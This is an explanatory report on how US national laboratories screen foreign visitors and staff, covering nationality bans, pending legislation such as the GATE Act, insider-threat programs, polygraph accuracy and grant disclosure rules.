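Suppose four scientists interested in batteries apply to work at or visit Berkeley Lab, which is not a national security laboratory and does no classified work.

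The first is a postdoctoral researcher who was born in Canada, has only Canadian citizenship and has never worked elsewhere. The job is basic research on how electrodes wear out. The postdoc submits a CV and visa documents, needs no indices check and can start once the laboratory has approved the request and recorded it in FACTS. The approval can last four years if the visa status remains valid that long.

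The second is a professor from Seoul who wants to spend two days discussing experiments with a research group. South Korea is on the Sensitive Countries List, so the professor needs a completed indices check and the department's approval before arriving. The host, who cannot be a Chinese national, should apply 60 days before the visit. If the professor returns within two years, the earlier check still counts, but the laboratory must file another request.

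The third is a Chinese citizen with a green card who has applied for a job developing a battery that is nearly ready for commercial use and outperforms anything on the market. The green card does not exempt the applicant from the enhanced review, but the laboratory can make a conditional job offer during the review. If the head of the site office declines to pursue the request, the applicant does not get the job. The laboratory could instead offer a post on the basic research, which would need an indices check and local approval but no decision by an Under Secretary.

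The fourth case involves a Chinese doctoral student at an American university who has won time on a beamline, an instrument that uses X-rays to examine materials. The student wants to test a battery as advanced as the one in the third case. The student fills in the questionnaire and waits for the indices check, but the user agreement exempts the student from the Risk Matrix review.

| Applicant | Indices check | Risk Matrix review | Highest decision | Notice at Berkeley Lab |
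|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian postdoc, basic research | None | None | Laboratory | About 21 days |
| South Korean visitor | Before arrival | None | Usually laboratory or site office | 60 days |
| Chinese green card holder, restricted job | Before starting | Enhanced review | Under Secretary | At least 60 days |
| Chinese beamline user | Before access | Exempt | Usually laboratory or site office | 60 days |

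### South Korea's place on the list

The department added South Korea to the Sensitive Countries List in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, and the listing took effect that April. The department said there were no new restrictions on scientific cooperation between the two countries. Joseph Yun, the acting US ambassador in Seoul, blamed the listing on the mishandling of sensitive information at laboratories. His explanation drew attention to the Idaho software case.

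The listing became more important when the department changed its rules at the end of 2025. South Korean visitors and new employees now generally have to wait until their checks are finished before they start, while Japanese scientists, for example, usually do not. South Koreans also get approvals that last half as long as those of most scientists from unlisted countries. They cannot have Chinese nationals as hosts, and they need a waiver to supervise staff with security clearances. South Koreans who use the science facilities can still start before their checks are finished.

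South Korea was still trying to get off the list in August 2026. Busan Haps, a South Korean news site, reported on August 6 that the government was stepping up its diplomacy on the issue during tariff negotiations with the United States. Removal would spare most South Korean visitors the 60-day wait, but it would not end the reviews.

### What auditors found

Laboratories have not always followed the order. In March 2008 the department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, reported that some laboratory officials had not verified foreign visitors' passports and visas. According to Lobsenz, who covered the audit for the trade publication Defense Daily, some officials had also given visitors sensitive information or computer access without making sure that counterintelligence reviews had taken place.

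The most serious lapses came after people's assignments had ended. At one laboratory, 14 of 27 foreign nationals in the auditors' sample still had site access they no longer needed. One visitor used a working badge to enter a laboratory twice after hours in the month after officials revoked the assignment. The visitor's background check had expired four months earlier. Nobody at the site could explain the visits, and officials learned of them only from the auditors.

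Friedman also reported that one laboratory under the National Nuclear Security Administration let visitors from countries not on the list bring their own laptops for use off the network. Counterintelligence officers there feared that these visitors would connect to the network anyway and download large amounts of data.

The audit shows how a laboratory can approve someone properly and then lose track of them, though it is 18 years old and Friedman did not report that any of these visitors had stolen anything. Under the 2026 order, FACTS automatically requests a new indices check before the old one expires, and laboratories must record the end of each person's access within 15 days. But recording this does not disable the person's badge, so someone at the laboratory must still turn it off.

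## Bans by nationality and their waivers

Since April 15, 2025, federal law has barred most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the nonpublic areas that the nuclear weapons laboratories use for weapons work, unless the Secretary of Energy certifies an exception to Congress. Until then, the ordinary access review decided whether they could enter. Supporters of the ban want to extend it to all 17 national laboratories.

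### From background reviews to exclusion

In October 1999, five months after the Cox Report, Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Energy to complete a background review before letting visitors from countries on the Sensitive Countries List into the nonpublic parts of a weapons laboratory. Congress also imposed a moratorium on these visits, with some waivers and exceptions, until officials had made certain certifications.

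Congress removed the moratorium from the statute in 2013 but kept the review, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on Access to National Security Laboratories by Foreign Visitors*. The department had to finish the review, but the law did not list any findings that would disqualify someone. The law also includes a nonbinding request that reviews take no more than 15 days, though the department now recommends allowing 45.

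In 2024 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 17 to 0 for a much broader rule. Section 436 of its annual bill would have barred nationals of hostile countries from every national laboratory unless the Secretary of Energy granted a waiver. Senator Mike Lee told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in February 2025 that opposition from its previous chairman, Joe Manchin of West Virginia, had kept the section out of that year's defense act.

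The act that Congress passed in December 2024 has two narrower provisions. Section 3112 bans citizens of four countries from nuclear weapons sites. Section 6432 covers all the national laboratories and requires the Department of Energy to have a policy for assessing the counterintelligence risk that certain foreign visitors and long-term researchers pose to the laboratories' work. The department says its March 2026 access order is that policy. Section 6432 doesn't ban anyone, so a laboratory outside the weapons sites can still admit a Chinese scientist after weighing the risk.

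### What section 3112 prohibits

Section 3112 applies to citizens and "agents" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which it calls covered foreign nations. It does not define "agent", so it is unclear whether a French physicist who represents a Chinese university would count.

The ban covers facilities that directly support the mission of the National Nuclear Security Administration and are located at a national security laboratory, a nuclear weapons production plant, or a site that supports nuclear propulsion for Navy ships. Areas open to the public are exempt. Green card holders, international nuclear inspectors, and people taking part in certain exchanges under treaties or other binding agreements are also exempt.

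The Secretary can waive the ban for one person at a time by certifying four things to Congress at least 30 days before the person enters:

- the visit is in the national security interests of the United States
- the person will not see classified or restricted data
- the department has consulted other relevant agencies about reducing the risks
- the background review found no previously unreported ties to a covered nation's military or intelligence organizations

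The fourth condition is that applicants have not hidden their ties. For example, a Russian physicist who listed two years of military service could still get a waiver, but one who left it out could not.

The law leaves two sizable gaps. It bans physical admission but does not mention remote access. It also lets the department admit people to parts of a site that are not directly associated with the weapons mission or directly funded to perform it. The nanotechnology user facility at Sandia where Jianyu Huang worked did open science, so a similar facility might fall outside the ban.

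The department's order is stricter than the statute on this point. It describes the ban as an "absolute prohibition" covering any facility of the three laboratories, and the relevant section omits the statute's exemption for green card holders. The department can probably be this strict, because the law preserves its power to admit these people but does not require it to do so. But a laboratory that followed the order literally would turn away Chinese green card holders whom Congress exempted.

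In December 2025 Congress re-enacted the ban on the same terms in the fiscal 2026 defense act. The ban is now in the part of the U.S. Code that deals with the armed forces.

### How many people the ban affected

The only public estimate of how many people the laboratories would have to fire appears to be a guess by Geraldine Richmond, the Biden administration's under secretary for science and innovation. Two months before the ban took effect, she told the Senate committee it would be "close to a thousand or something like that". Richmond had already left office, and another official had overseen the weapons laboratories.

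Richmond's figure seems high if it refers only to employees. According to Lee and Senator Tom Cotton, the 17 laboratories employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025. A thousand dismissals would be nearly half that number, although the ban also covers Russians and Iranians. The figure is more plausible if she included visitors and temporary researchers. She also said the laboratories' directors had accepted the ban and would be ready by the deadline.

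The department does not appear to have published the number of people who lost access at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore or Sandia, or the number of waivers. Congress should be able to count the waivers, because each one requires a certification. The count would help show whether officials rarely make exceptions, as a handful of waivers would suggest, or still consider many of these scientists worth the risk, as several hundred would.

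### The GATE Act

In March 2025, Cotton and five Republican colleagues introduced the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) to revive the rule Congress had dropped. The bill would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories. The bill omits Belarus, though the department treats it as a country of risk.

Unlike section 3112, the bill covers access to a laboratory's information and technology as well as its premises. A Chinese astronomer in Chicago would need a waiver to log in to a Berkeley supercomputer. The bill has no exception for nuclear inspectors, so a Russian inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency would presumably need a waiver too.

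The GATE Act would end existing approvals on the day it became law. A Chinese postdoctoral researcher partway through an experiment at Argonne could lose access that day. Section 3112, by contrast, gave the weapons laboratories nearly four months to prepare.

To grant a waiver, the Secretary of Energy would have to certify that the benefits to the United States outweigh the national security and economic risks. The Secretary would first have to consult the department's intelligence director and one of four senior FBI officials, then notify six congressional committees within 30 days after granting the waiver. This deadline is looser than the one in section 3112, which requires notice before the person arrives.

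The number of requests could still be a problem. The laboratories had roughly 3,400 Chinese employees and long-term researchers in fiscal 2025, though some have green cards and would not need a waiver. If the laboratories wanted to keep even one in 10 of these people through waivers, the Secretary would have to make 340 certifications, each after consulting one of the four FBI officials.

### The House funding condition

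The House Intelligence Committee has proposed a funding condition instead of a direct ban. According to the committee's summary (2026), its fiscal 2027 bill would deny money from the National Intelligence Program, the main budget for US intelligence agencies, to any national laboratory that does not refuse entry to people from countries of concern.

The effect would depend on how much intelligence work a laboratory does. A laboratory that does none could keep its Chinese staff without losing funding, while one that relies on that work for funding would have a strong reason to exclude them, even from unrelated basic science projects.

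| | Section 3112 | GATE Act | House intelligence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill | Bill |
| Laboratories | The three national security laboratories, plus weapons plants and naval propulsion sites | All 17 | Those that receive intelligence program money |
| Countries | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The same four and Cuba | "Countries of concern", such as China, Russia and Iran |
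| Green card holders | Exempt | Exempt | Not mentioned in the committee's summary |
| Remote access | Not mentioned | Covered | Summary refers only to entry |
| Waiver | Secretary certifies four conditions | Secretary certifies that benefits outweigh risks | Not mentioned in the summary |
| Notice to Congress | At least 30 days before entry | Within 30 days after the waiver | Not mentioned in the summary |

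A separate House bill from July 2026 would withhold intelligence agencies' research money from laboratories that lack certain security measures, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9660* (2026). The bill went to the House Intelligence Committee.

### Where the bills stand

The GATE Act has not left committee in either chamber. Its Senate sponsors say Democrats on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee are blocking it (Capitol Releases, 2026). Lee chairs that committee and Republicans hold a majority, so the Democrats could not vote the bill down alone.

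Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina introduced a House version on August 13, 2026, and it went to the House Science Committee (LegiScan, *GATE Act of 2026*, 2026). His July draft, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has the same terms as the Senate bill. Harrigan introduced the bill with no cosponsors listed, although the Washington Free Beacon expected broad bipartisan support. Both versions will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless lawmakers pass them or attach them to another bill.

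Such measures are usually attached to the annual defense bill. The House passed its fiscal 2027 version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Exchange Monitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had agreed on. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes an intelligence authorization act as one of its nine divisions. The House funding condition would become law this way only if it is in that division, both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it.

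The Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027, which the Select Committee on Intelligence sent to the full Senate in May, took a different approach from the House's. None of its section headings mentions a laboratory ban, although Cotton, who chairs the committee, promised at the 2025 hearing to champion one there.

### The argument from China's intelligence law

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In their June 2026 letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, published by Sen. Mike Lee's office, Cotton and Lee argued that the law binds every Chinese citizen at the laboratories, wherever they live. They asked how the department takes this into account.

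The argument for bans by nationality applies even to Chinese scientists who are not spies. Senator James Risch of Idaho told the 2025 hearing that a student or engineer from China might have no bad intentions, but that the Communist Party questions returning students and treats what they know as its own. The best reason for treating nationality as a risk in itself is that a background review cannot rule out pressure that begins after the review is over.

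However, the existence of a legal duty does not show how often China invokes it against laboratory scientists, and neither senator gave a figure. China can also apply pressure without relying on the law. Anna Puglisi, the former counterintelligence officer, agreed at the hearing that China could put immense pressure on its nationals in the laboratories, and described some of its behavior toward scientists as "extralegal". Threats to a scientist's parents in Wuhan could work just as well on someone who has become a US citizen.

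The GATE Act's exemption for green card holders is also hard to reconcile with the argument based on China's intelligence law, because Chinese green card holders are still Chinese citizens and the law applies to them too. Cotton told the hearing that permanent residents were not his concern. A green card may be a reasonable sign that someone plans to stay in the United States, but exempting people for that reason means judging them by their ties to both countries rather than by the Chinese law alone. The argument also does not apply to Russians, Iranians, North Koreans or Cubans.

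### Scale and the difficulty of vetting

Supporters also argue that if thousands of Chinese nationals work at or use the laboratories each year, even a very low rate of theft could produce serious losses, and that counterintelligence officers cannot watch everyone closely. Paul Dabbar, the former under secretary, wanted requests for Chinese access to be denied by default. He said his office had required high-level approval for such access, but that officials had since delegated many decisions to the laboratories.

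Dabbar had also heard that a Chinese employee could recommend a visiting group from China and perhaps approve it. The department's 2026 order rules this out, but it does not go as far as Dabbar's other proposal, that under secretaries personally approve every hire, visit and meeting involving a country of risk, not only access to restricted research.

Cotton and Lee wrote that the department had "not substantially reduced this exposure". Their figures cover fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, so they cannot show whether the department's changes worked. The department began requiring checks before arrival that December, and the weapons laboratory ban was in force for less than half of the fiscal year. The senators also asked whether the department intends to cap Chinese participation in unclassified research, and what assessments it has made of the laboratories and programs where Chinese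 nationals are concentrated. The department does not appear to have replied publicly to their letter, or to the one that Cotton and other senators sent in January 2026.

Vetting is hard because many of the relevant records are in China. An indices check cannot search them, and the access questionnaire relies on honest answers. Puglisi said the US system mainly looks for intelligence officers, military uses and illegal acts, while China also gathers technology through scientists, students and business people.

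A ban with waivers does not solve this problem, because the department relies on the same background review, with the same missing records, to grant a waiver under section 3112. When officials don't know enough about a person, the ban keeps that person out. That makes sense for a warhead laboratory but is harder to justify for a facility where most of the work will appear in journals.

Senator Angus King of Maine thought the risk might be greater at universities, which have no counterintelligence staff of their own. If so, a ban that pushed Chinese researchers from Berkeley Lab into a nearby university department could leave them less closely supervised.

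Puglisi did not call for a complete ban, and warned that either "closing our eyes or closing our doors" would benefit China. She proposed a national center to give institutions open-source information about foreign partners, and a faster route for researchers who accept clear standards in advance. Both could help a laboratory notice a military affiliation that is already public in Chinese-language sources, though neither would reveal records that the Chinese government conceals.

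### Lost expertise and published research

The main argument against a wider ban is that it would keep out people whose work the United States wants. King asked the witnesses about the "opportunity cost" of turning away brilliant researchers. Richmond said Chinese scientists continue to make important contributions at the laboratories. Senator Martin Heinrich mentioned Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, who came from wartime enemy countries and helped build the first atomic bomb. But both had immigrated to the United States, so an exemption for permanent residents would probably have covered them.

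Dabbar responded that the department could use waivers to keep exceptional people. Waivers would work better for established scientists than for young researchers, whom laboratories often hire before anyone can show that they are exceptional. Few candidates with another job offer will wait for a Cabinet secretary to decide on a waiver.

Dismissals also create a security risk. Richmond warned that adversaries could easily recruit people the weapons laboratories had to dismiss. Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar point with his story of the rocket scientist who went back to China after losing access to secret work. A ban on new applicants would avoid most of this danger, but the GATE Act would also remove people who already know how the laboratories work.

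Richmond also argued that lawmakers should distinguish technology with real economic or military value from open science, whose results anyone can read. Risch disagreed, saying the United States should never have given China its open science. Puglisi supported open science but worried about the unpublished data and know-how behind it.

Puglisi's objection applies most to people who work alongside laboratory staff every day, and less to remote users who run their own code on a shared supercomputer, although those users still get valuable computing time. The GATE Act treats both groups the same way. A ban limited to long-term posts and restricted research would address most of her concern with a smaller loss of published results.

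### US citizens and people who fled

A nationality ban does not stop insiders who are US citizens, including all five people convicted in the laboratory cases described earlier. Cassidy raised this problem at the hearing, and Richmond said that some American scientists had gone to China because they needed money. Heinrich objected that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, were getting access to federal information systems without proper checks. Lee replied that the president has the authority to decide who sees what in the administration.

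This is a good argument against relying on a ban alone, but a weak one against having a ban. A ban would have kept out the Chinese employees whom Dabbar accused of stealing inventions, but no public evidence shows how many thefts it would prevent.

The bans also exclude some people who have the most reason to oppose their home governments. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the hearing that many immigrants behind American breakthroughs had come because they wanted to live in a free country. An Iranian engineer who has asylum but not yet a green card is still an Iranian citizen, so section 3112 bars them from weapons work sites, and the GATE Act would extend the ban to every laboratory.

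Congress could add refugees and people with asylum to the exemption for permanent residents. Export control law already treats both groups like permanent residents. They can generally apply for a green card after a year in the United States, and the bans stop applying once they have it. A supporter of the bans could object that governments plant agents among refugees and threaten relatives who stay behind. Those are reasons for careful review, and the Secretary could grant a waiver after one. But even with an exemption, both groups would still go through the department's ordinary access review.

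## Detecting theft by people who already have access

Visa checks, access reviews and nationality bans mostly apply before a person starts work. After that, a laboratory has to detect when people it trusts, whether US citizens or foreign nationals, misuse their access. The Department of Energy created a program for this in 2014, but auditors found it still incomplete in 2023. The department has since rewritten the program's rules and changed its leadership. It also bars laboratory staff from certain foreign talent programs and gives some employees polygraph (lie detector) tests, which a scientific panel judged too inaccurate to identify the few spies among many employees.

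### How an insider threat program works

The simplest protection is to limit what each person can access. People with a security clearance may read a secret at that level only if they need it for their job. Some materials have stricter controls. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Security* (2023), people in charge of items such as nuclear explosives must keep each other or the items in view.

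Laboratories also record what people do on computers. The Department of Energy's current order, *Insider Threat Program* (2024), requires monitoring on classified systems. The software must be able to log keystrokes, capture screens and emails, copy the files a person handles, and send alerts about unusual activity. The order requires monitoring on unclassified systems only "where feasible".

Information also comes from people trained to notice warning signs. Staff take this training within 30 days of starting and every year afterward, as do guest researchers and facility users who stay six months or more. The signs include unreported foreign travel, serious debt, unexplained wealth and attempts to enter restricted areas. One of the order's examples is an employee who is heavily in debt but pays cash for a new sports car.

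A government-wide directive from 2017 requires people with clearances to report foreign travel, continuing foreign contacts and serious money trouble. The government now checks on them continuously rather than only every few years. These checks give federal reviewers thousands of extra decisions each month, according to the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security*, a budget document for the Office of Science.

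A central team, the Analysis and Referral Center, combines all this with personnel and security records. Each site also has a working group with members from counterintelligence, human resources, cybersecurity and physical security.

Suppose an engineer at Los Alamos copies an unusual number of design files late one night. The software alerts the central team, which finds that the engineer has large debts and took an unreported trip abroad. The team refers the case to the laboratory's working group, which must send an update every 30 days until it resolves the case. Except in emergencies, counterintelligence officers look at the case before anyone else acts, so that a manager does not tip off a possible spy. If they find signs that a foreign power has received classified information, the department must tell the FBI.

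Suspicious behavior may have an innocent explanation, such as a deadline and a family funeral. The order therefore restricts the records to program staff who need them, and requires whistleblower protections and a yearly privacy assessment.

This kind of monitoring is weakest where most foreign nationals work. The federal standards require it only on classified networks, which are largely closed to people without US citizenship. The reactor software in the Idaho case was unclassified. In 2023, department officials told GAO that they planned to monitor all unclassified networks by 2027.

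### What GAO found in 2023

In 2011, after an Army intelligence analyst leaked many classified documents, President Barack Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider threat programs. A federal task force issued 26 minimum standards the next year. The Department of Energy started its program in 2014 and extended it beyond classified information to people, buildings, equipment and nuclear material.

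GAO found that by 2023 the department still had not fully met seven of the 26 standards. It did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it could not tell how many it was failing to monitor. Outside reviewers had made about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, and the department kept no complete list of what it had done about them. The department had asked NASA reviewers for help, but they ended their work early because it was not acting on their advice. The reviewers reported that department officials had said more documentation could lead to more accountability.

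Divided leadership was a large part of the problem. The program's senior official worked in the security office, but the central team belonged to the counterintelligence office and did not always share its cases. The official who was supposed to run the program could therefore be unaware of the most serious suspicions.

The department's inspector general found that laboratory contractors withheld information from the central team because they feared losing their contracts. None of the local working groups received dedicated funding, and some made few or no reports.

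The cost of better monitoring was modest for a department that runs nuclear weapons sites. A counterintelligence official estimated that full coverage of classified and unclassified networks would cost $50 million for software and equipment, plus $5 million for 20 more analysts, over five years. One contractor quoted the equivalent of $2,000 per person for 20,000 users and $680 per person for 100,000. The office that managed the program had an average budget of $3 million a year.

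GAO's study is evidence of weak detection rather than of widespread theft. The department recorded about 250 unclassified insider incidents in 2017 and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were accidents, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. The malicious case that GAO described involved bribery, not stolen research. But the department's program does not monitor every network, so it will undercount thefts.

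### What the department has fixed

The department issued its new order in December 2024 and gave sites 180 days to carry it out or submit a schedule for doing so. The order has a provision for each of the seven standards.

| Federal standard | Problem in 2023 | Requirement in the 2024 order |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly training for cleared staff | Varied by site | Training within 30 days, then every year |
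| Proof of training | Department could not confirm who had finished | Sites must keep records and supply them on request |
| Monitoring of all classified networks | Gaps of unknown size | Monitoring with tools the central team provides or approves |
| Access to sensitive records | No procedures for requesting them | Sites must write procedures with the central team |
| Privacy training for program staff | Informal and uneven | Training at the start and every year |
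| Reviews of legal compliance | No formal arrangement | Senior official must assign people to do regular reviews |
| Annual report | None after the 2017 edition | Report to the Secretary of Energy |

By May 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations, four because of the order's wording and one because annual reports had resumed. The two still open are for the department to track outside reviewers' findings and to work out what money, staff and technology the program needs. The closures show that the department has better rules, but not that all its classified networks are now monitored or that contractors have become more willing to report problems.

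Limited funding may also hold back improvements. The Office of Science's security budget was $190 million in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and the department requested the same amount for 2026. The budget pays for nearly 550 physical security staff and 170 cybersecurity staff, who protect sites with more than 94,000 employees, guests and users.

The department ended the divided leadership in September 2025 by moving the program into the intelligence and counterintelligence office. That office's director is now also the program's senior official, according to a Department of Energy management order (2026), so one person can see the suspicions and decide what to do about them. However, the Director of National Intelligence advised the department in 2022 to make the program independent of both security and counterintelligence. An office that mainly looks for spies may pay less attention to fraud or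 threats of violence, which the program also covers.

### Outside work for foreign governments

Monitoring can catch someone copying files, but it may miss a scientist who advises a second employer abroad. To address this, the Department of Energy's Order 486.1A, *Foreign Government Sponsored or Affiliated Activities* (2020), restricts outside work for countries of risk. It covers laboratory staff of any nationality, so it would have applied to Turab Lookman.

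The order completely bans participation in these countries' government talent programs. It restricts most other ties, including jobs, grants, paid travel and honorary professorships, unless the department grants an exemption. Ordinary collaboration on a paper for publication does not need an exemption, even if the foreign partner contributes equipment or materials.

The definition of a foreign employer includes any business that a national of a country of risk owns, controls or influences. Read literally, it means a Berkeley chemist would need an exemption to advise a California company owned by a Chinese citizen. But a paid post at a South Korean government institute falls outside the order, because South Korea is not a country of risk.

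Suppose an American physicist at Argonne discloses an unpaid visiting professorship in Beijing. The laboratory, the Department of Energy's local office and counterintelligence staff first decide whether the professorship counts as a talent program. If it does, the physicist must give up either the professorship or the laboratory work. If it does not, the laboratory can request an exemption, but the physicist must still pause either the professorship or the laboratory work within 30 days, until the department decides.

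The request then goes through the local office, an advisory group, the responsible program offices, an Under Secretary and the Deputy Secretary before it reaches the Secretary of Energy, who can delegate the decision to the Deputy Secretary. The Office of Science has a laboratory policy office that processes requests from its ten laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Research Security* page. The order sets no deadline for an answer, and many scientists would presumably drop an honorary title rather than wait.

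Federal employees of the department face an earlier check. They must consult its ethics official before they even discuss such a position.

The talent program ban applies to university researchers when they do research at a laboratory site, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE O 486.1A, Foreign Government Sponsored or Affiliated Activities Frequently Asked Questions*. Berkeley Lab's *Affiliate disclosure of foreign government sponsored affiliated activities* (2020) requires affiliates, non-employees who work with the laboratory, to complete a disclosure before the laboratory extends their appointments. Researchers who come only under a user facility agreement are exempt.

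Laboratories must report every known case to the department each quarter, including the country, the technical field and the money involved. These reports could show how common such ties are, but the department does not appear to publish them. The reports also depend largely on honest disclosure, so they can miss people who deliberately hide a foreign job.

### The polygraph example

A polygraph measures heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. After the Wen Ho Lee case, Congress expanded polygraph testing at the laboratories, and the Department of Energy asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, to review the science behind polygraphs.

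The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that polygraph tests about a specific event can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection." Screening is harder because the examiner has no particular event to ask about. A question such as "Have you ever revealed classified information?" can worry an honest person who once said slightly too much at a conference.

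The council illustrated the difficulty with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. An examiner can set the test to flag people readily or only when their responses are very suspicious.

| | Flags people readily | Flags few people |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent people who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
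| Chance that a flagged person is a spy | 0.5 percent | 4.9 percent |

Each column covers 10 spies and 9,990 innocent people. The last row is the number of spies flagged divided by the total number of people flagged. In the first column, that is 8 ÷ (8 + 1,598), or about 1 in 200.

The same calculation works for any test:

chance that a flagged person is guilty = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *s* is the share of guilty people the test flags, *f* is the share of innocent people it flags, and *p* is the share of the whole group that is guilty. In the first column *s* is 0.8, *f* is about 0.16 and *p* is 0.001. Failing the test makes someone five times as likely to be a spy, but this raises the chance only from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent.

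The test in the second column misses eight of the 10 spies, although it looks better because it is right about 99.5 percent of the people. Passing everyone would give the right result for 99.9 percent of them.

Real polygraphs are probably less accurate than the example assumes. Its accuracy index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90 percent of the time. The median in the laboratory experiments was 0.86, and the National Research Council thought such experiments overstated accuracy in practice. If test scores follow bell curves, catching eight spies at an index of 0.86 would require flagging roughly 2,500 innocent people. Trained spies might also learn to control their responses.

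### Deterrence, confessions and current policy

Defenders of the polygraph argue that it can be useful even if it doesn't identify spies. People who expect a test may decide not to steal anything or not to apply for the job, and others confess to violations during the interview. The National Research Council accepted that polygraph programs probably have some value of this kind and found many anecdotal reports of confessions.

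But these benefits depend on people believing the test works, whether or not it does. The council found no evidence that people confess more readily during a real polygraph test than during a fake one they think is real. It was more worried about security officials who believe in the test, because they might relax other precautions around a spy who had passed. It concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening laboratory employees, and that a failed test should lead only to further investigation.

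Congress directed the department to revise its program in light of the study, as the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) recounts. The resulting rule took effect in October 2006 and appears to remain the basis of department policy. It ended routine polygraph screening of people whom the department had no specific reason to test. People in certain sensitive jobs instead undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, and take a polygraph if the evaluation raises unresolved questions about foreign ties. The department can also test people after a specific incident, at random, or when another agency requires it for joint work. It may not dismiss people or deny them access solely because they failed a test.

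This policy follows most of the council's advice. Testing people whose evaluations raised a concern makes more sense than testing everyone, because that group is likely to contain a higher share of spies. Random tests don't have that advantage, and their main value is probably deterrence.

### Nationality and other warning signs

The results of screening depend as much on how rare the offense is as on how good the test is. The next table applies the polygraph's error rates from the first column of the council's example to groups with different numbers of spies.

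| Spies among 10,000 people | Spies flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,440 | 36 percent |
| 100 | 80 | 1,584 | 4.8 percent |
| 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5 percent |
| 1 | 0.8 on average | 1,600 | 0.05 percent |

Nationality can be used as a test in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the 10,000 employees include 1,000 Chinese nationals and that five of the 10 spies are among them. A Chinese national would be nine times as likely to be a spy as an employee of another nationality, but 99.5 percent of the Chinese nationals would still be innocent. Excluding all 1,000 would remove five spies and 995 innocent people, and leave the other five spies in place.

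Whether screening is worthwhile depends on what spies could take and what happens to the people flagged. An extra records check does little harm to an innocent scientist, but a ban takes away their job. If the concern is instead that China could pressure its citizens later, the calculation would require the share who would give in, which nobody has measured.

Computer alerts can also flag many innocent people. The Department of Energy and its contractors employ more than 130,000 people, so an alert that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them in a year would produce over 1,300 false alarms.

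Combining several signs can help, which is the best argument for a central team. If the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph took a second test with the same error rates, about six spies and 256 innocent people would fail both, so 2.4 percent of this smaller group would be spies. A third test would raise that share to about 11 percent, but only about five of the original 10 spies would remain in the group.

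Combining tests works only if their errors are unrelated. A scientist with elderly parents in Wuhan may travel to China, call people there and send money, setting off three warnings for one innocent reason. An analyst who counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will overestimate the risk. The polygraph might add a fourth, because the National Research Council found some evidence that honest people from stigmatized groups can show the reactions expected of liars.

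## What grant applicants must disclose and how agencies judge it

Agencies that fund university research cannot monitor grant recipients as a laboratory can monitor its staff's computer use, so they rely mainly on what applicants disclose about their jobs, money and foreign ties. Officials then decide whether to fund the project, fund it with conditions or refuse it. The agencies' written policies favor conditions over refusal, but the main agencies do not appear to publish how often they use either.

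### The forms and certifications

The current system dates from National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021. It directed research agencies to require disclosures, set consequences for violations and share information about them, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026). *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026) notes that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had already begun drafting policies after a 2019 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a ban on malign foreign talent recruitment programs and a training requirement.

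Suppose a chemist at a state university applies to the Department of Energy for a grant to study battery electrodes. The chemist fills in two forms that most agencies now share: a biographical sketch, which covers degrees and appointments, and a list of current and pending support for the chemist's research. Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* reminds applicants to include foreign positions and in-kind resources, such as free laboratory space.

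Four of the five largest funders of outside research had adopted the shared forms by August 2025, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to follow by January 2026. University officials said the forms had made disclosure clearer and less burdensome, according to GAO's *Agencies Should Assess Safeguards Against Discrimination* (2026).

The chemist must also certify that they do not belong to a malign talent program and that they have taken research security training. The Department of Energy accepts a free course of about four hours, which applicants must finish within the 12 months before they apply. The university certifies that everyone the rule covers has taken the training. The rule always covers the project's leaders and can cover a postdoc or graduate student who contributes substantially.

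A false answer on the new certifications could be harder to defend in court than the one Feng Tao gave on a university form, because the certifications go to the agency, which uses them to decide whether to award the grant.

Any university with more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must have a research security program, according to NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*. Under White House guidelines from July 2024, the program covers cybersecurity, foreign travel security, research security training and export control training. Researchers at smaller institutions fill in the same forms, but their employers may have no one assigned to check them.

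### The legal test for a malign talent program

The CHIPS Act defines a malign program by its terms and its sponsor, so a program can qualify without appearing on any list. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, reproduces the definition in its guide to reviewing proposals. The definition has three conditions, and a program must meet all of them to qualify.

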